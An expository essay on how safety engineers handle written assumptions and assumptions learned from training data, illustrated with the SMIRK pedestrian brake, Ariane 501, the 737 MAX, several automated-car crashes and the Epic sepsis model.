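# Written and learned assumptions in safety engineering, and how verification changes when assumptions come from training data

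## What an assumption does in a safety argument, and what training changes

Safety engineering means finding out how a technical system could hurt people, reducing that danger, and giving reasons to believe the remaining danger is acceptable. Those reasons always include claims about the world. An emergency brake stops a car in time only if the road gives the tyres enough grip. An infusion pump delivers the right dose only if the nurse has entered the patient's weight in the unit the software uses. Conditions like these are assumptions. They must hold for a safety claim to be true of the real system, and they could turn out false.

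An assumption is explicit if someone has written it down where a reviewer can find, challenge and check it, and implicit if the system depends on it but nobody has written it down. Machine learning has added a new source of implicit assumptions because engineers now build some components, especially those that interpret camera images and medical scans, by fitting them to examples instead of programming them from requirements. Such a component can acquire learned assumptions, meaning that it comes to depend on conditions that merely happened to hold throughout its examples. For instance, if every pedestrian in the pictures stood upright, the component may work only for upright pedestrians, although no engineer decided that it should.

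### How assumptions connect software to the world

The basic vocabulary comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, which is the computer that engineers will program, from the environment, which is the part of the world it interacts with. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment, for example that when someone presses the button for a floor, the lift goes there. A specification states what the machine must do at its boundary, purely in terms of signals it shares with the environment, so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about lifts. "System" is a looser word for the machine plus any sensors, motors or brakes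 that engineers deliver with it.

The requirement concerns the position of the lift car, which the machine can neither sense nor move directly. The machine can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor, so facts about the equipment have to connect those actions and readings to the car's position. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and a car whose motor stops on the way up coasts a further 8 inches. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts 11 inches, the same program still has no bugs, but it leaves the car 2.75 inches too high, and passengers trip on the step.

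Jackson writes the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the statements about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that one can deduce R from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything the deduction needs, such as the coasting distance, must therefore appear in E. Jackson worked on these ideas with the computer scientist Pamela Zave, and Zave describes their joint paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, also from 1997, as the point where the work matured into a framework.

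In their lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) write D, for "domain knowledge", in place of E and call the result the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. They apply it to a traffic light. The specification is that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. Meeting the specification ensures the requirement only if drivers obey the law, cars function correctly, and the hardware and power supply work. Once these assumptions are written down, engineers can ask how likely each is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. Where power cuts are common, they might add a backup battery so that the lights flash red in every direction during a cut.

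The formula's weakness is that it treats everything in D as true. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from the *Four dark corners* paper, gives "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" the same definition, and the logic does not distinguish measured facts from untested assumptions. Jackson adds that E must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and a new system can change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict. Engineers therefore need to check both whether the component meets its specification (verification) and whether the specification and its assumptions fit the real use (validation). Testing the program against S, however extensive, cannot establish the latter.

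### Safety cases, and when a proof carries over to the road

Engineers collect this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many of them draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram describes the step from a claim to the smaller claims beneath it, and a circle points to a piece of evidence. A context box fixes the scope of a claim, for instance by citing the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the standard defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".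 An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument below that claim.

In one example in the standard, the argument is that the system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard, and the oval beside it reads "All credible hazards have been identified". The diagram offers no evidence for this assumption, and the argument fails if it is false. The oval serves its purpose by showing reviewers where the argument lacks support, but ovals can record only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down.

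A similar gap opens when the evidence is a mathematical proof. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, study cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under software control, and give a formula for the step from the proof to the machine:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is a mathematical model of the system, x is the material that engineers used in designing or checking it, including any training data, w is the real system, e is its surroundings in operation, and u is the combination of all four. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that if the guarantee Ĝ holds of m, and the assumption A holds of u, then the corresponding guarantee G holds of w. For example, engineers might prove that a car travelling at 70 km/h stops within 27 metres, using equations in which the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second.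 The proof applies to a real car only on a road where its tyres and brakes slow it at that rate.

The proof shows that the car will stop in time if assumption A holds. If A fails, the car may still stop in time, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

Jackson's E contained only statements about the world. Li and colleagues allow an assumption to relate the world to a dataset. Their main example is "no distribution shift", which means that the system's observations in use follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. They also require that an assumption could be either true or false. They gathered 423 assumptions from research papers and excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because nobody could say what would count as a violation.

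### An emergency brake as a written rule

A brake that stops a car for pedestrians is a good test case because half of it is an ordinary calculation and half is a learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the design of such a brake, called SMIRK, with a complete safety case for its learned part. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against putting it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead. When the time to collision with one of them drops below four seconds, the software passes the current camera image to a trained detector. If the detector classifies the object as a pedestrian and the image passes some plausibility checks, the car brakes at full power.

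The radar half rests on one division. Time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. An engineer writing out the assumptions behind that rule might produce this list:

- R1. From the moment of the calculation until the predicted impact, the car (if it does not brake) and the object keep a constant speed and direction.
- R2. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h.
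- R3. The radar detects a person at every distance up to 100 metres.
- R4. The measured closing speed is within 0.5 metres per second of the true one.
- R5. Road, tyres and brakes together slow the car by at least 7 metres per second every second.

R1 and R2 follow SMIRK's own documents. The others are typical entries with illustrative figures.

At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. Borg and colleagues set accuracy targets for the camera detector out to 80 metres, so the targets cover a pedestrian who is standing still four seconds before a collision. The fastest pace that SMIRK's operational design domain allows for a pedestrian is just under 15 km/h. Someone running towards the car at that speed is 94 metres away four seconds before a collision, which is beyond the range of the accuracy targets. The targets begin to apply at 80 metres, when about 3.4 seconds remain.

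R1 is the weak entry. Suppose a pedestrian waiting 1.5 metres from the car's path starts walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second when the car is one second away. The radar rule predicts no collision until the pedestrian moves. By then the car is 19 metres away and needs 27 metres to stop, so even with instant braking it reaches the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. Someone could find this problem without a test, because the assumption of "constant speed and direction" was written down and they could ask what happens when a person starts walking.

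### How engineers train and test the camera half

Nobody can write the corresponding rule for a camera, because the image reaches the software as a grid of brightness values and no formula picks out a person from such a grid. So engineers collect images and have people, or a simulator, mark each pedestrian with a box. They then run each image through a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A scoring formula, the training objective, measures how far the network's boxes lie from the marked ones. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this over the whole collection many times to produce the final set of weights.

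A network can do well on its training images by memorising their quirks, so engineers keep some images back and measure the error rate on those. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which Borg and colleagues followed, asks for three separate datasets. Developers build the model with development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. A separate team holds the verification data, which is chosen to make the model fail, and keeps its details from the developers. Otherwise the developers could tune the model to pass those particular images without fixing the general weakness they exposed.

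Held-out testing is good at detecting memorisation but much weaker at detecting a gap that all the data sets share. If the camera crew went out only by day, the held-out images are all daytime images too. Similarly, a detector that misses everyone lying in the road can still get a perfect score if nobody in the test images is lying in the road.

Assumptions enter at every step of this process, starting with the choice of scenes. Borg and colleagues took their pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. Their non-pedestrians were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and one of their main lessons was that such artificial counter-examples have limited value. They recorded these limits, but a crew filming real streets may not record the similar choices it makes when it picks a route and a time of day.

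The labels add further assumptions. Someone must decide whether a person in a wheelchair or on a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and the network will reproduce that decision. The way people settle on labels can also affect a model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists chose each label first by majority vote and later by discussing the case until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels.

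Preprocessing, the clean-up of data before training, often introduces risky assumptions that are easy to miss. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, many of the records used to predict heart disease lack a blood pressure reading, so the developers estimate the missing values from the patient's age. This assumes that patients without a reading resemble patients with one, which is doubtful if doctors measure the patients they worry about.

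If engineers split the frames of a video at random into training and test data, nearly identical pictures of the same person end up in both sets, and the test partly measures memorization. Borg and colleagues avoided this by using different human figures in each dataset. As a result, the development data contained three adults and no child, although the system's stated domain includes children. The child appears only in the verification data.

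Last, the training objective includes an assumption about how serious different mistakes are. A plain objective treats errors of the same size alike, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70. In SMIRK, the two mistakes to balance are missing a pedestrian, where the driver can still brake, and braking hard for no reason, where the driver can do little. Borg and colleagues set that balance in the formula they used to choose among candidate models, and they advise teams to agree on it openly.

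### What the detector might have taken from its footage

A version of the detector for real roads, trained on daytime footage of upright adults, might have learned assumptions from that footage.

| Possible learned assumption | What in the footage would produce it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| L1. A pedestrian is taller than wide | Everyone stands, walks or runs | Someone who has fallen or is crouching |
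| L2. A pedestrian has adult size and proportions | No children | A child close to the car |
| L3. Light falls on a pedestrian from above | Filming by day | Headlights at night |
| L4. A pedestrian has two visible legs | Light clothing, clear views | A long coat, a pushchair, a parked car in front |
| L5. A pedestrian appears against a typical roadside | A few filming routes | A tunnel, a snowfield, a petrol station |

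The word "might" is needed because these five entries are an outsider's guesses, whereas the five on the radar list came from the reasoning behind the rule. Training on daytime footage could produce a detector that fails at night or one that copes, because the images don't determine how the detector will handle darkness. The list may therefore include entries that are false of this detector and omit the one that will matter.

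Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, offers a way to say exactly when a learned assumption does harm. He describes the safety requirement on a learned component as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever an input i satisfies the written assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G. Learned assumptions shrink the set of inputs for which G holds, but the contract still stands if that set covers every input that A admits. Borg and colleagues wrote into their requirements that SMIRK need only recognise people in upright poses, so a detector that relies on L1 would not breach its contract, even if it ignored people lying in the road. The written domain includes children but the development data did not, so a detector that relies on adult proportions (L2) would breach the contract.

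### Why checks on the code stop short

Conventional software assurance relies on tracing each piece of code to the requirement it serves, having a colleague read the code, and measuring coverage, the share of lines and branches that the tests have exercised. All three help engineers find the assumptions in the radar rule. Engineers can trace the division to the four-second threshold and then to R1. A reviewer who sees distance divided by closing speed knows that the formula depends on constant speed, even if R1 is missing from the documents. A coverage report might show that no test included an object moving away from the car.

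The program that runs the detector's network is short and general. It multiplies, adds, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. A trace links the program to a requirement such as "identify pedestrians within 80 metres" but can't go further, because no requirement corresponds to any single weight. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic is right. Code coverage comes close to 100% after a few images, because every image runs nearly the same code.

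Suppose two detectors have identical source code, but one is trained only on footage of upright adults and the other on footage that also includes people who have fallen. The first may miss a person lying in the road and the second may not. A check of the code alone must give the same result for both, because they differ only in their training data and the resulting weights. Burton therefore keeps the established methods for the software that trains and runs the network, where they catch faults such as division by zero, but considers them poorly suited to shortcomings in the trained model.

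Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, describe the same break in aviation. Under DO-178C, the main guidance document for aircraft software, developers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones, which are precise enough that they often contain formulas, and then write code from them. Banks and Ashmore argue that with a learned component, the training data take the place of the low-level requirements. They give an invented example of a network that must tell whether a drone has landed on rough ground. The high-level requirement lists four inputs, such as height and vertical acceleration, and four possible answers, from "in air" to "landed". A very gentle touchdown on wet ground can look like flight, because the laser altimeter misreads and the accelerometers barely register. Only the recorded landings and their labels determine what the network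 should answer. Banks and Ashmore judged that practice at the time could adequately meet two of five general principles of software safety for learned components: identifying the safety requirements of the whole system, and matching the degree of confidence to the risk. They judged that it fell short on the other three, which are carrying the intent of the requirements down into the details, showing that the software satisfies the requirements, and finding hazards that the software itself introduces.

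Developers can write down some of the missing specification, but not all of it. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves undefined what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the brake can tolerate. Developers can specify all of these. But Banks and Ashmore observe that if engineers could spell out the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool. People use it for tasks they can't fully specify. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states, and attributes the gap to the complexity of the surroundings, the system and the task.

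Ordinary code can also have implicit assumptions. The radar division depends on constant speed even if nobody writes R1 down. Jackson's paper opens with failures of this kind, in which the software met its specification but the reasoning about the environment was wrong. The Ariane 501 rocket, which broke up in 1996 while running software from an earlier launcher, is a famous example. Jackson holds that any general statement about the physical world is open to an unlimited number of exceptions, so more diligence could not produce a complete list of assumptions. Learned components also have explicit assumptions, and SMIRK's documents state many of them.

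A learned component is therefore likely to hold more assumptions that nobody chose, and a reviewer has to look for them outside the source code. SMIRK includes a small hand-written module of common-sense rules, one of which is that pedestrians do not fly. A reviewer can read that rule in the source code and object that a person just struck by another car may well be in the air. To find out whether SMIRK's learned detector depends on people standing upright, the reviewer has to go through the training footage, or put a dummy on the road and see whether the car brakes.

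## What accidents and field failures show about unstated assumptions

After a serious accident, investigators can often search a system's code, documents and test records for the assumption that failed. Their reports allow a rough comparison between conventional systems and systems with learned components. In the conventional cases, a rocket and an airliner, investigators identified the false assumption and showed where engineers had relied on it. In the learned cases, automated cars and a hospital warning system, the public record describes in some detail what the software did wrong but contains much less about why.

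### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up on its maiden flight in June 1996 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a launcher's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was running as a backup. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to an error that shut down both systems within about 0.05 seconds of each other, some 30 seconds after lift-off. The active system then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study in system engineering, puts the loss at about 370 million US dollars and the delay to the programme at a year.

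The error arose when the software converted a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity, from a floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, which used almost the same unit, the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The calculation also served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The Ariane 4 engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989.

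Engineers had looked for this kind of fault by analysing every operation that could raise an error, and had found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected four of them and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision. The Board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and concluded that the volume of project documents had left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The assumption was therefore, for practical purposes, implicit to anyone who had not been party to the decision.

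Checking the assumption for Ariane 5 required the rocket's trajectory data, but the partners had agreed to leave that data out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier therefore had no reason to test the unit against it. When engineers simulated the complete flight, they used software in place of the two real units. The Board judged that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals was feasible and would have exposed the fault.

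The error led to disaster because of a broader assumption. The programme's engineers thought of failures as random hardware faults, which a backup can cover, so the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any exception. But the backup ran identical software, so a design error would disable both units at once.

The Board recommended a review of all flight software. Reviewers were to identify "all implicit assumptions made by the code and its justification documents" about the values that equipment supplies, and to check each one against the restrictions on that equipment's use (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). That is a large job, but a reviewer knows where to start, because the code contains a finite number of conversions and the original engineers had already examined all of them.

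### The 737 MAX, where the false assumption was on paper

An explicit assumption can be just as wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

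Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists four assumptions behind the assessment, including that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and act immediately to counter it. Boeing took these assumptions from guidance by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and applied them across all its models. Partly because of them, it rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and brings less demanding design requirements.

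Boeing also tested the assumption in a simulator, but engineers moved the stabilizer, the surface on the tail that MCAS controls, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the written assessment had examined how this combination would affect the pilots' choice of procedure.

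Boeing expected pilots to respond in four seconds, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The Indonesian investigators' final report, as described in NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, puts the figure at three seconds and adds that the accident crew and the crew that met the same fault the evening before each took about eight. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing pilot recognised and handled a similar malfunction in about four seconds, but another needed more than ten and called the condition "catastrophic". According to the House committee, six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the slower result, but apparently nobody at the company told the FAA about it. The committee also cites an international review panel that could find no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction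 times.

CBS News reported that Boeing had acknowledged its assumptions about pilots' response time were wrong. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes Indonesian investigators as noting that those assumptions had been consistent with industry guidelines. The false assumption was therefore in the safety assessment, and the regulator's guidance supported it. It concerned human behaviour, so neither a bug in the code nor any training data explains it. Because the assumption was written down, it could have been properly checked, and Boeing already had a result that should have prompted a check.

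### Three failures of automated cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between unknown object and vehicle before changing the label to bicycle.

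The software used an object's recent positions, and a "goal" that depended on its class, to predict where it would go. It predicted that a vehicle would normally continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. As a result, its predictions alternated between an object standing still and one travelling along the next lane, even though the sensors had followed a person walking steadily across the road for several seconds.

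The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. It had also ruled out hard braking when that could no longer prevent a collision. The company relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show.

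At least two assumptions failed in the prediction software. One was that an object would keep its label long enough for its track to be useful. The other was that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks. The software gave pedestrians elsewhere no goal, and the NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber's staff knew that people crossed in such places, but the design of the prediction software did not reflect this. In its final report, the NTSB noted that the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, that operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and that the company had trained them for it.

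The NTSB treated the discarded tracks and the missing goal as design decisions. The wrong labels are harder to explain. The report on the car's automation attributes them to the woman crossing where there was no crosswalk, which the design did not allow for, but it does not describe how her location affected the classification. The training images may have contained too few people pushing bicycles, but the report does not mention training data. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changed. In a simulation using the recorded sensor data, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. That version included other changes, so the result does not show what had been wrong with the classifier.

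A much less serious collision in San Francisco left a similar gap. On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the company's filing with the US road safety regulator, describes how the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out, before the rear one blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted motion of the front section instead of the actual motion of the rear.

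The assumption that the two halves of a bus move together is sound, but relying on it was a mistake when the front half was out of sight and the visible half was braking. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which accompanied the filing, attributes the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and reports that all 300 affected systems had a corrected version by 25 March, two days after the collision. A release can contain new hand-written code, a newly trained model or both, and Cruise did not specify which. The recall form gives the "Description of the Cause" as "NR", for "not reported". Training data with too few half-hidden buses and a programmer's rule for jointed vehicles are equally plausible causes.

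The third case involved an obvious requirement. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles because some of them had driven past such buses. It had installed an update the month before, but the school district in Austin, Texas, continued to report violations, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

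Here the requirement was explicit, and the failed assumption was that the cars would meet it whenever they encountered a stopped bus. A camera network might have missed the lights or the stop arm, or planning software might have misjudged when the car could move off again, and the violations alone would not show which. The continued violations suggest that the first repair did not cover some situations involving stopped buses.

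### A sepsis warning that worked less well elsewhere

In medicine, a learned component can perform poorly for years without causing an event that anyone would investigate as an accident. The Epic Sepsis Model is a scoring formula, fitted to past patient records, that alerts hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, developed it using about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders published a large test.

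Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 7% of the stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

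The assumption that failed was that the developer's accuracy figures would hold in another hospital and for the doctors' intended use. A warning is useful only if it comes before staff have recognised the problem. Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at the same university. When they counted only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, it fell to about the level of chance.

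The Epic sepsis model comes closer to exposing a learned assumption than any of the road cases. Hospital records reflect what doctors already suspect, for example through the tests they order, and a model fitted to those records can learn to depend on these signs. It will then appear to predict sepsis while partly repeating the doctors' own judgement. The drop in accuracy is what we would expect if the Epic model did this, but this explanation is inferred from the model's outputs. Differences between hospitals and between definitions of sepsis could also explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

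### Were conventional assumptions ever really explicit?

One could object that contrasting written with learned assumptions makes conventional engineering look better than it is. Outside reviewers could not see the assumption that led to the Ariane 501 failure, and the one in the 737 MAX was visible but false. If good documentation did not help in either case, perhaps the assumptions in conventional engineering were never really explicit.

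The year after the Ariane accident, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that a programming method in which every routine states its preconditions would probably have prevented it. They said the code would have contained a line limiting horizontal bias, and any competent quality team would have checked that line against the new rocket. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that this depended on a chain of events. The programmers would have had to write the condition down, although they considered a violation improbable, and they would have had to write it correctly. Garlington showed that Jézéquel and Meyer's own sample condition had errors. It applied to a number that was already an integer, whereas the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer, and it set no lower limit for negative values.

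Even a correctly documented assumption would have helped only if a reviewer knew enough to check it. Garlington doubted that the supplier's reviewers knew enough about the complete rocket, and pointed out that they lacked the trajectory because the partners had deliberately left it out. A reviewer with a long list of assumptions would have had little reason to challenge one that everybody had accepted. A similar problem arose later with the 737 MAX, whose assumptions were written down and approved by the regulator while the evidence against them stayed in Boeing's files.

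The objection therefore succeeds against the strong claim that conventional engineers write down their assumptions and check them. It is less effective against the weaker claim that people can find those assumptions when they look for them. The Ariane investigators recovered both units from the wreckage and found a record of the failure in their memory. They identified the unprotected conversion in the source code, found the reasoning behind it and reproduced the failure in simulation. They also saw which four variables had protection and which three did not. An engineer with the trajectory data could have checked the same variables before the flight.

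Once the engineers had located the assumption, they could also correct it with narrow changes. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that they would switch off the alignment function after lift-off and stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault. The first change's effect on the rest of the flight is easy to work out, since the function has no use after lift-off. But these repairs did not show that the remaining software was sound, because the attitudes that had hidden one assumption could have hidden others. ESA therefore also ordered a re-examination of all the rocket's software and more realistic testing.

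A learned classifier has no comparable place to make the change. If Uber's engineers had found that their network failed on people pushing bicycles, they could have added images of such people and retrained it. But training adjusts all the weights together, so the new version might have done worse on something else, and they would have had to repeat all their tests. They could also have changed the ordinary code around the network, as Uber did when it stopped discarding tracks. That change makes a wrong label less dangerous, and a reviewer can inspect it line by line, but it doesn't change the network's own assumptions.

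Written and learned assumptions therefore differ in degree, mainly in how easily people can trace and repair them. The 737 MAX also shows a limit to the advantage of conventional systems, because reading the MCAS code would not have told engineers how quickly a startled pilot reacts. Engineers have always needed experiments to test assumptions about people and about much of the rest of the world.

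### Why cases cannot supply a rate

Accident reports cover only failures that were visible and that somebody had the authority to investigate. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion, but its trajectory never triggered the error, so those flights led to no inquiry. A car whose pedestrian detector depends on people standing upright could likewise drive for years without meeting someone lying in the road. Nobody knows how many systems have false assumptions that haven't yet caused a failure, so nobody can estimate from these cases what share of assumptions are false, or what share of the false ones lead to harm.

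Cruise's experience shows that driving many miles does little to reveal unstated assumptions. When one of its cars hit a bus, the fleet had driven more than a million miles without a human driver, and Cruise found no other collision with the same cause. That is reasonable evidence that this sequence of events was rare, but it doesn't show how many other assumptions in the software could fail in other rare situations. Fleet-wide crash rates have the same limitation, because they count crashes without identifying the assumptions behind them.

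The published causes are also a biased sample. Investigators can read a faulty conversion in source code and quote a sentence from a safety assessment, but a gap in the training data leaves no similar written evidence, and manufacturers can leave the cause blank on a recall form. A tally of these reports would probably undercount failures that began in the data. Correcting the tally by guesswork would be no better, since some of the unexplained failures may be ordinary programming mistakes. The reports also can't be used to estimate how often engineers write their assumptions down, because that requires looking at ordinary projects, including the many in which nothing has gone wrong.

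## How often engineers and researchers write assumptions down

Some researchers have counted the assumptions in published papers. Others have interviewed engineers about what they write down when they order training data. Such studies can show which kinds of assumption people record and which they struggle to put into words. They cannot show what share of all assumptions people record, because nobody can count the unwritten ones.

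### Assumptions in research papers

Li and colleagues developed their formula for carrying a proof over to a real machine for a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024. Of these papers, 43 concerned verification, 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance (methods for checking or correcting a system while it runs). They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in the papers.

They looked for claims about a system's behaviour and the conditions attached to them, including those introduced by phrases such as "given" or "provided that". For each assumption they recorded the passage, a falsifiable paraphrase, the guarantee it supported, and the paper's stated consequence if the assumption failed. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "human behaviour", and sorted the tags into four categories. They coded between 10% and 20% of the material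 twice to check for consistency.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the mathematics represents the system and how faithful it is, including properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, and outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
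| Sensing and perception | Sensor noise and delay, reliability of detection | 8.5% |

Each percentage is a share of the 637 tags assigned to the 423 assumptions. The 8.5% in the last row means that few of the recorded assumptions concerned sensing or perception, not that researchers record only 8.5% of the sensing assumptions they rely on.

Safety was the most common type of guarantee. But assumptions about how well the system must perceive its surroundings made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or of a workable plan. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and Ozay as an example of good practice. The proof holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer can check against a sensor log.

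Researchers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even in papers whose systems used them. The few they stated typically concerned properties set in training, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. More often, they treated the network as a generic smooth function, so readers cannot tell what the guarantee requires of it. Even a Lipschitz bound would reveal little about learned assumptions, because a detector that fails to detect anyone lying in the road can still have an output that changes smoothly.

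Li and colleagues make four recommendations. Researchers should say whether a guarantee depends on the system's starting state and, if it does, describe the permitted states. They should specify the sensing quality they need, for example a maximum delay or a minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects, and show how the results change when that quality varies. For a neural network, they should report at least a few measured properties, such as a Lipschitz bound or the limits of its operating domain. Finally, they should express uncertainty in a standard form:

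Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability covers chance events in operation, Ω, and the outer one covers chance in collecting the data, D. Suppose α is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If a team repeated its data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting systems would keep the guarantee on at least 99% of their journeys.

The choice of papers affects all these figures. Li and colleagues excluded papers without obvious guarantees, and they think their sample over-represents modelling and verification and under-represents perception and deployment. That may partly explain the low share for sensing. Page limits may also have led researchers to omit conditions they had recorded elsewhere. But researchers who offer a guarantee have an unusually good reason to state its conditions, so papers without guarantees may well state fewer.

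### What engineers say about specifying data

Companies and academics produce different documents, and companies rarely publish theirs, so most of the evidence about company practice comes from interviews. For an early study, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. They proposed a new class of requirement, data requirements, which are checkable statements of what a dataset must contain and how it must be labelled. One interviewee, who had more than 20 years' experience, doubted that data scientists could specify their data, saying "You could try, but it won't help".

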